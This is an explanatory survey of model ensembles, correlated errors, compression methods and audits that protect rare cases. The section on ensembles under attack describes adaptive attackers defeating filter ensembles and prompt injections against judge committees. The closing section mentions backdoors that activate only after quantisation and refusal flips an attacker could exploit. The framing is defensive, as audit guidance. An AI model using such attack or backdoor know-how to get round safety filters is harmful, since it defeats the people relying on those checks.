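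The formula describes how much the share of correct votes varies, and doesn't give the error rate of the majority. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates that rate for a simplified case with two possible answers. Each model has a normally distributed score on every question and is wrong if its score is too low. The scores of any two models have correlation ρ. As the number of models grows, the error rate of the vote approaches

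lowest error rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) ÷ √ρ)

where e is each model's own error rate, Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a certain value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If e is 10%, the vote's error rate can't fall below about 1% when ρ is 0.3, or about 5% when ρ is 0.6. If ρ is 1, it stays at 10%.

As with repeated samples from one model, voting can still succeed if the wrong answers differ from one another. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that this can happen in open-ended reasoning, where there are many ways to be wrong.

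Similar models can also leave people with fewer alternatives. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that it ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared errors may not explain the whole difference.

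### When the majority overrules the right answer

Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, measured how often a vote loses an answer that the best model had right. The study combined 17 models that answer questions about images. They belonged to eight families, and five of the models came from the same one. Bugaud estimates that, because of shared errors, the 17 models were worth only about three independent voters. On a test of 20,001 questions, the vote gave more weight to models with higher accuracy:

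| Type of question | Share of questions | Best model's score | Vote's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models correct | 41.6% | 97.8% | 97.9% |
| Best model and majority correct | 47.7% | 91.5% | 91.7% |
| Best model correct, majority wrong | 2.5% | 78.9% | 0% |
| Best model wrong, another model correct | 7.1% | 0% | 30.6% |
| All models wrong | 1.1% | 0% | 0% |

The vote scores 0% in the third row because of how Bugaud defined that group. The scores in the first three rows are below 100% because the test gives partial credit. The ensemble lost about 2.0 points overall by overruling the best model and gained about 2.2 by correcting it on other questions. The best model and the vote therefore had almost the same overall score, 86.3% and 86.7%, even though they failed on different questions.

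Bugaud also tried giving each family one vote so that the largest family could not dominate. This recovered 26 points in the third row but lost 1.5 points in the second, which contains 19 times as many questions, so the two roughly cancelled out. A small program trained to choose among the proposed answers, based on which models and how many families supported each one, was more successful. On another test, it scored 66.5%, compared with 64.3% for the best model and 64.0% for the weighted vote.

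In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to these shared errors, but weaker models may also have outvoted stronger ones. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper takes this as a sign of collective knowledge, but if each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

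### Disagreement as an alarm

A developer can treat disagreement as a warning and send the input to a person instead of letting the majority decide. In the earlier example, three classifiers each got 95% of common inputs and 40% of rare inputs right. They would disagree on about 14% of the common inputs and 72% of the rare ones. If a person correctly answered every input on which they disagreed, accuracy on rare inputs would be 78%, compared with 35% for the majority vote. The person would have to check about 15% of all inputs, and only one in 20 of the inputs they checked would be rare.

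Some safety systems already worked this way in the 1980s. Knight and Leveson report that the Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs to control the flaps and slats on its wings. If their outputs differed too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. Railway signals around Gothenburg in Sweden turned red if two programs gave different results. With only two programs, a disagreement didn't show which was right, but both systems had a safe response to it. Taking the lowest score from several reward models is similarly cautious.

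Disagreement can't reveal an error that every model makes. If the three classifiers in the example were identical, they would never disagree and no rare input would reach the person. The same problem arises when the reviewer is another language model. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, partly because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given.

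Goel and colleagues found that judge models gave higher scores to models more similar to them, even after accounting for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for Llama). *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) recommends examining the reasoning behind the answers instead of only counting votes. This could help when a minority has a better argument, if the reviewer can recognise it.

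### Ensembles under attack

An attacker can search for inputs that every member of an ensemble gets wrong. Suppose three filters each stop 90% of harmful inputs and miss the rest independently. A harmful input then has a 0.1% chance of getting past all three. But an attacker who tries 1,000 different inputs, each with that chance, has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

An adaptive attacker, who designs the attack for the particular defence, can do much better than random attempts. An attacker who knows the members' weights can treat the ensemble as one large network and search for harmful changes to the input. If the system raises an alarm when its members disagree, the attacker can search for an input that makes them agree on a wrong answer. Without the weights, the attacker may be able to prepare the attack on a similar model, because models with similar training often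 have the same weaknesses.

Combining several weak defences has generally not stopped adaptive attackers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a majority vote stays correct if more than half of the members would each give the correct answer under every change the attacker can make. Three weak defences don't meet this condition if each of them can be fooled by some allowed change. Their vote might still be correct if no single change fools two of them at once, but an adaptive attacker will look for one that does.

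The same work reports that committees of language models were better judges against prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in the text under review. A committee can therefore make some attacks harder, but success against a fixed set of attacks doesn't show that it would withstand one designed to fool most of its members.

### Cheaper ensembles

Five separate networks take about five times as much computation to train and run as one, and five times as much storage. Weight averaging combines the networks into one by averaging their weights, and the result takes much less computation to run and much less storage than the ensemble. This doesn't work with every set of networks, because two networks can do the same task with their units in a different order.

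For example, suppose a network must output the absolute value of its input, so that 3 and −3 both give 3. Each of its two units multiplies the input by a weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network then adds the two outputs. It works with weights of 1 and −1, or of −1 and 1. But the average of these two sets of weights is 0 and 0, so a network with the averaged weights outputs 0 for every input. Averaging the outputs of the two original networks would have given the right answer.

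Developers can reduce this problem by averaging the weights of models tuned from the same starting network, or of copies saved at different stages of one training run. If the weights are similar enough, the resulting network's output will be close to the average of the original outputs. It can therefore keep some of the ensemble's accuracy, but it can't show where the models disagree. If one of five models recognised a rare input and the others didn't, the spread of their predictions could reveal this, while the averaged network would give only one prediction. Training a single network to imitate the ensemble's average has the same drawback.

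The members can also share most of their weights. If five members share 90% of a network's weights and each has its own version of the other 10%, the ensemble takes up 1.4 times as much storage as one network. Lee and colleagues' network with several output heads is an ensemble of this kind. Monte Carlo dropout goes further and uses one set of weights for every prediction.

Ensemble members that share weights can still disagree, but Ovadia and colleagues' results suggest that sharing reduces the benefit of ensembling. Under distribution shift, their ensembles of separately trained networks were more accurate than Monte Carlo dropout and methods that varied only the last layer.

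## Testing compressed models and protecting rare cases

A developer who compresses a model usually still has the original, and can run both on the same inputs to see which answers changed. An audit based on this comparison has five steps:

1. Test the exact compressed version that people will use.
2. Report the results separately for each class, group of people, language and answer format.
3. Count the answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.
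4. Compare these counts with the differences between two ordinary training runs.
5. Have people label the inputs on which the full and compressed models disagree.

### Choosing what to test

Two quantised copies of one model can differ in bit width, calibration data and software, so test results for one may not hold for the other. Results for similar models can't replace testing the copy itself, because different models lost abilities in different orders when quantised with GPTQ.

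Developers often don't report results separately for each class. Biswas examined a small sample of recent papers that prune intrusion detectors and explain their pruning method, and none reported results by class. A random test set may also contain too few rare inputs to be useful. If a disease appears in one image out of 1,000, a test set of 10,000 will contain about ten examples, and a drop from eight correct to six after compression could easily be chance. The developer has to deliberately collect more examples of that disease.

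In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci recommend comparing tasks that use the same answer format, correcting for guessing, and counting format errors separately from wrong answers. In their tests of function calling, 68% of the errors caused by damage to the model were format failures, and 77% of these still contained the right function and arguments. A program that tolerated format errors could therefore have used about half of the failed calls.

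Wang and Bagci also offer a way to decide which abilities to test most thoroughly. They predict accuracy after compression by

accuracy after = chance + (accuracy before − chance) × exp(−n × h)

where chance is the score from guessing, and n and h are again the task's fragility and the strength of the damage. They estimate h from the compressed model's results on four tasks, and take n from experiments that damaged models at random. Suppose a model scores 85% on a test where guessing scores 25%, and h is 0.3. The predicted accuracy is 69% if n is 1 and 58% if n is 2.

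The median error of these predictions was 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 for the assumption that every ability declines equally. Predictions based on fragilities measured in other model families were almost as accurate as those based on the model's own. These errors are too large for the predictions to replace testing, but the predictions can show where a large loss is likely. They apply only to short answers.

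### Counting flipped answers

An answer flips when compression changes it from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compression usually changed a language model's average accuracy by 2% or less, even though 5% or more of its answers could flip. Almost no answers flipped with one quantisation method, but up to 13.6% flipped with others. Compressed models with many flips also did significantly worse than the originals on another task, which GPT-4 judged.

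In the invented example below, both models answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, but 6% of the answers flip.

| | English | Swahili | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 735 | 35 | 770 |
| Only the full model right | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Only the compressed model right | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Both models wrong | 135 | 35 | 170 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Overall, the 30 losses and 30 gains cancel out, but accuracy in Swahili falls from 60% to 40%. If each of the 30 Swahili flips were equally likely to go either way, the chance of 25 or more being losses would be about 1 in 6,000. Even an auditor who checked 20 languages would be very unlikely to find such a result by chance.

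If 5% of answers flip between two training runs of the full model, 6% flipping after compression is unremarkable. Between equally good runs, about as many answers should flip from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so an auditor should look for groups in which most flips are from right to wrong. For rare inputs, one pair of runs may not be enough to show the normal variation.

Hooker and colleagues trained 30 networks for each compression level to find their pruning identified exemplars, but few developers can afford to train a large language model even twice. Developers can instead compress the same trained model several times, using different calibration samples. Comparing the results shows how much the losses depend on the sample, but not how much they would vary between training runs.

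### Labelling the disagreements

To measure the effect of compression on real inputs, people need to label only those on which the models disagree. When both models give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so that input does not affect the difference between them:

change in accuracy = (gains − losses) ÷ number of inputs

Suppose a developer runs the original and compressed models on 10,000 inputs and they disagree on 700. People need to label only those 700. If they find 350 inputs that only the original model got right, 250 that only the compressed model got right, and 100 that both got wrong in different ways, then compression lowered accuracy on the 10,000 inputs by one percentage point. The developer can work this out without knowing either model's accuracy.

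Rare inputs are likely to be overrepresented among the disagreements, as rare diseases were in Holste and colleagues' experiments. Labelling the disagreements may therefore reveal a kind of input the developer had not thought to test.

The people who label the answers should not know which model gave each one. Several people should judge each input, because many disagreements will be about ambiguous cases. They should be able to mark an answer as correct but less precise, such as "the 15th century" for the date the Azores were discovered.

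### Monitoring without labels

It would be cheaper to detect damage from a model's outputs alone. Wang and Bagci tested three signals that need no labelled answers:

- how much more often the model broke the required format when it had to write an answer twice
- how much worse it predicted a fixed text
- how far its predictions on that text had moved from the full model's, measured by KL divergence

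They fitted the relationship between each signal and the loss of correct answers on seven models, then used it to predict the loss in an eighth. They repeated this with each model in turn as the eighth, which gave 547 test cases. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always guessing the average loss, and negative for worse ones. It was 0.38 for format failures, −0.88 for the fixed text and −0.15 for KL divergence.

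The text-based signals average over many tokens, so they can also hide worse performance on rare text. Suppose 1% of the tokens are of a rare kind and compression raises the loss on each of them by 1. The average loss rises by only 0.01, which would raise a perplexity of 8 to about 8.08.

Wang and Bagci also found that damaged models remained too confident. Their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy, and their wrong answers were still fluent and in the requested form. A signal might work better within a single model, but the developer would need labelled results from several compressed versions of that model to interpret the signal.

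### More varied calibration text

If an audit finds a loss, the developer can try compressing the model again with different calibration data, but a larger random sample may change very little. Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Matters*, compared pruning based on 128 random texts with pruning based on 1,024 and found that the two matched on 98–99% of the weights.

ZipCal selects texts for the variety of their vocabulary. It first takes the text with the most distinct tokens, then repeatedly adds the one that contributes the most tokens not yet in the sample. If the sample already covers "the", "cat" and "sat", a text that adds "umbrella" and "fish" ranks above one that adds only "dog", however often "dog" occurs in the full collection. Pruning with ZipCal's texts matched pruning with randomly chosen texts on only about 90% of the weights.

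A sample chosen in this way represents rare tokens better and common ones worse. Across five datasets, Monaco and colleagues found that ZipCal lowered the KL divergence between the calibration sample and its source by 3–61% for rare tokens and raised it by 62–168% for the most frequent tenth. These figures measure the calibration text, not the compressed model's performance.

The effect on the models was much smaller. Monaco and colleagues compressed Llama-3.1-8B with Wanda, GPTQ and AWQ, a quantisation method that protects the weights most important on the calibration text. ZipCal did better than random texts in 24 of 33 comparisons and raised average scores by 0.6 to 0.9 points. The largest gain was on ANLI, a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy after GPTQ rose from 46.5% to 53.9%.

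A version that draws on several kinds of text seemed to do better still. With Wanda, it scored two points higher on average than COLA, a slower selection method. But the lead falls to about 0.8 points without one knowledge test, on which the pruned model scored 76.4% and the original only 62.3%. It is hard to see why pruning would raise that score by 14 points.

ZipCal takes about 11 seconds to choose the texts, while COLA takes about 40 minutes for a model of this size because it runs the candidate texts through the model. But the tests did not separate rare facts from common ones, so they don't show that ZipCal protects rare inputs. Monaco and colleagues also found that the number of rare tokens in a sample predicted performance only weakly, while the overall variety of tokens predicted it much better.

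ZipCal's texts also tend to be longer. When Monaco and colleagues cut every text to 64 tokens, ZipCal did 2.9 points worse than COLA with Wanda and 2.6 points better with AWQ. Part of its advantage with Wanda may therefore come from the longer texts.

### A minimum number of weights in each layer

Removing the same share of weights from every layer can disconnect parts of a very small layer, as happened in the intrusion detector. If a filter has k weights and pruning removes 80% of the layer's weights at random, the chance that the filter loses all of them is

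0.8ᵏ

This is 51% for a filter with three weights, 13% for one with nine and 0.2% for one with 27. The risk is therefore serious mainly in layers whose filters have very few weights.

Leaving the first layer unpruned or ranking the weights of the whole network together protected the intrusion detector without changing its size or speed. Biswas identified the kinds of traffic that the detectors handled worst in one set of data, then measured errors on those kinds in another, because using the same examples for both could exaggerate the damage. Uniformly pruned detectors mislabelled 72% of this traffic, compared with 50% when the first layer was left intact and 47% before pruning.

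When all weights are ranked together, pruning to very high sparsity can remove an entire layer if its weights are small. Biswas points to earlier work that prevents this by setting a minimum number of weights for each layer. Keeping the minimum in a small layer has little effect on the total, although the program may have to remove a few more weights elsewhere to reach the same sparsity.

A minimum for the whole layer doesn't guarantee that every filter receives input, so a developer should also check each filter. Neither the minimum nor this check protects a rare class whose information is spread across large layers.

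### Pruning that takes account of bias

SparseGPT keeps each layer's outputs on the calibration text as close as possible to the originals. In Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, the calibration text consists of pairs of sentences that differ in the group they mention, such as "Women don't know how to drive" and "Men don't know how to drive". For each pair, the method minimises

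error = ½ × (change in output A)² + ½ × (change in output B)² + (change in A − B)²

A and B are a layer's outputs for the two sentences. The last term discourages pruning from changing the difference between them.

Suppose two weights have size 1. The first weight multiplies an input that is 1 in both sentences, and the second weight multiplies an input that is 1 in the first sentence and 0 in the second. Without the last term, removing the first weight would cause an error of 1 and removing the second weight would cause an error of 0.5, so the program would remove the second weight, which distinguishes the groups. With the last term, the errors would be 1 and 1.5, so it would remove the first weight.

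Proskurina and colleagues tested pruned models on UnQover and BBQ questions that do not give enough information to choose between two people. One question says that Susie and Charles are taking a driving test and asks who is likely to fail. The correct answer is "not stated". The table shows how often models gave that answer before and after pruning removed a quarter of their weights.

| Model and test | Original | SparseGPT | Debias-SparseGPT |
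|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UnQover | 30.1% | 35.6% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BBQ | 76.4% | 67.1% | 70.7% |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B, UnQover | 17.4% | 17.8% | 21.5% |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B, BBQ | 41.6% | 37.0% | 37.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, UnQover | 73.2% | 70.6% | 74.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, BBQ | 86.3% | 85.4% | 86.6% |

The new method did better than SparseGPT in all six comparisons, though the gain in Vicuna's BBQ score was not statistically significant. Its perplexity and MMLU scores were about the same as SparseGPT's.

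The largest gain was on UnQover, where the pruned Llama gave the correct answer twice as often as the original. It is also the hardest gain to explain, because the method is meant to preserve the original model's treatment of the two groups, and nothing in the formula favours "not stated". The sentence pairs may have had some other effect on the model, perhaps making it less likely to choose a person. That would raise these scores even if the model also did not choose when the text did give the answer.

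The computation grows with the size of the model at the same rate as in SparseGPT. The additional work is writing the sentence pairs. The last term protects only the differences that someone thought to include, and it can also preserve an unfair difference already in the original model.

### Distillation

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from soft targets, the probabilities that a large model (the teacher) gives to each answer. Suppose the teacher gives a photograph of a cow a probability of 0.95 for "cow", 0.049 for "bison" and 0.001 for "truck". An ordinary label would be just "cow", but the soft target also shows that the animal looks much more like a bison than a truck. The student can learn something about bison from photographs of cows, which is useful if the training data contains few bison.

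Developers often make the second choices more prominent by raising each probability to the power 1/T, then rescaling them to add up to 1. T is called the temperature. With T at 2, the probabilities in the example become 0.79, 0.18 and 0.03.

The student may still fail to match the teacher's answers on rare inputs if its training data includes few such inputs. It also copies the teacher's mistakes. Some abilities can decline much more than others, as Minitron-Depth's poor performance in mathematics showed.

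One remedy is to give rare classes more weight in the student's loss. If a class makes up 1% of the examples and each of those examples counts ten times, the class contributes about 9% of the total weight. Weighting requires the developer to know which examples are rare. A mislabelled example in the class also counts ten times, and the student may become less accurate on common inputs.

When the teacher is an ensemble, the developer can preserve the members' disagreement by giving the student a separate output for each member, or by training it to predict the average and spread of their predictions. But the members often agree on examples they have all memorised, so the student may see too little disagreement to learn from. The student therefore needs training inputs that the members did not train on, preferably including unusual ones.

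Distillation requires another round of training, with the teacher's predictions for every example, so it costs much more than choosing new calibration text.

### Sending uncertain inputs to the full model

A developer can also keep the full model as a fallback. The compressed model processes every input first. If its confidence is below a chosen threshold, the system passes the input to the full model and returns the full model's answer instead.

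If the compressed model uses a quarter as much compute as the full one, and the system passes 20% of inputs on to the full model, the average compute per input is 0.25 + 0.20, or 45% of what the full model would use alone. If the system passes on 75% of inputs, there is no saving. The system also has to store both models, so this doesn't help on a device with too little memory for the full one, unless the device can send inputs elsewhere.

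Sending low-confidence answers to the full model fails when the compressed model is confidently wrong. If newly wrong answers have a median confidence of 0.5, the middle of the range that Wu and colleagues measured, a threshold of 0.5 catches only half of them. A higher threshold catches more, but it also sends more correct answers to the full model.

A system can pass an input to the full model for reasons other than the compressed model's low confidence. If an audit shows that compression has made answers in Bengali worse, the system can send every Bengali question to the full model. This works even when the compressed model is confident, as long as the system can recognise the affected inputs.

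### Combining compression methods

Developers often prune a model and then quantise it, and the combined damage can exceed the sum of the separate losses. To extend Wang and Bagci's account of margins, suppose pruning and quantisation each change an answer's lead over its closest alternative by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1. Their combined effect has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

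| Initial lead | Lost after one method | Lost after both |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 7.9% |

An answer with a lead of 2 is more than three times as likely to be lost after both methods as after one.

Pruning and rounding can also overlap, so that their combined damage is less than the sum of the damage each does alone. Coarse rounding turns the smallest weights into zero anyway, so pruning those weights first does little extra harm. But if both methods use the same calibration text, they may both worsen performance on the same rare inputs, because that text doesn't adequately represent them.

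A developer can measure how pruning and quantisation interact by testing the full model, a version with each method alone and a version with both. Suppose accuracy on a rare group is 80% in the full model, 76% after pruning, 78% after quantisation and 70% after both. If the separate losses of 4 and 2 points simply added up, accuracy after both would be 74%, so combining the methods lowers it by a further 4 points. Testing all four versions on the same inputs also shows whether the extra errors occur on inputs that the model still answered correctly after either method alone.

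### Safety after quantisation

Recent tests have given mixed results on how compression affects safety. In Ferrara's tests, the refusal rate stayed about the same at every quantised level, but the 2026 study of critical weight protection found larger changes in other languages than in English. In a small comparison by von Rad and colleagues, general performance was a poor predictor of safety.

Results on fairness conflict too. According to Proskurina and colleagues, studies from 2023 and 2025 found that compression widened performance gaps between demographic groups, while a 2022 study found that pruning could make toxic or stereotypical outputs less likely.

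A stable refusal rate can also hide flips in individual responses. If the full and quantised models each refuse 980 of 1,000 harmful requests, they may comply with the same 20 or with different ones. If all 20 are different, the quantised model complies with 20 requests that the full model refused. An attacker needs only one that works, so the audit should list these requests as well as compare the rates. It should also count the harmless requests that only the compressed model refuses.

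If a model refuses all of 300 harmful requests chosen at random, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Testing several languages with the same precision requires 300 such requests in each.

Some failures are deliberate. Biswas describes earlier research on backdoors (harmful behaviours that an attacker hides in a model) that become active only after quantisation or pruning. A safety test of the uncompressed model would miss such a backdoor.
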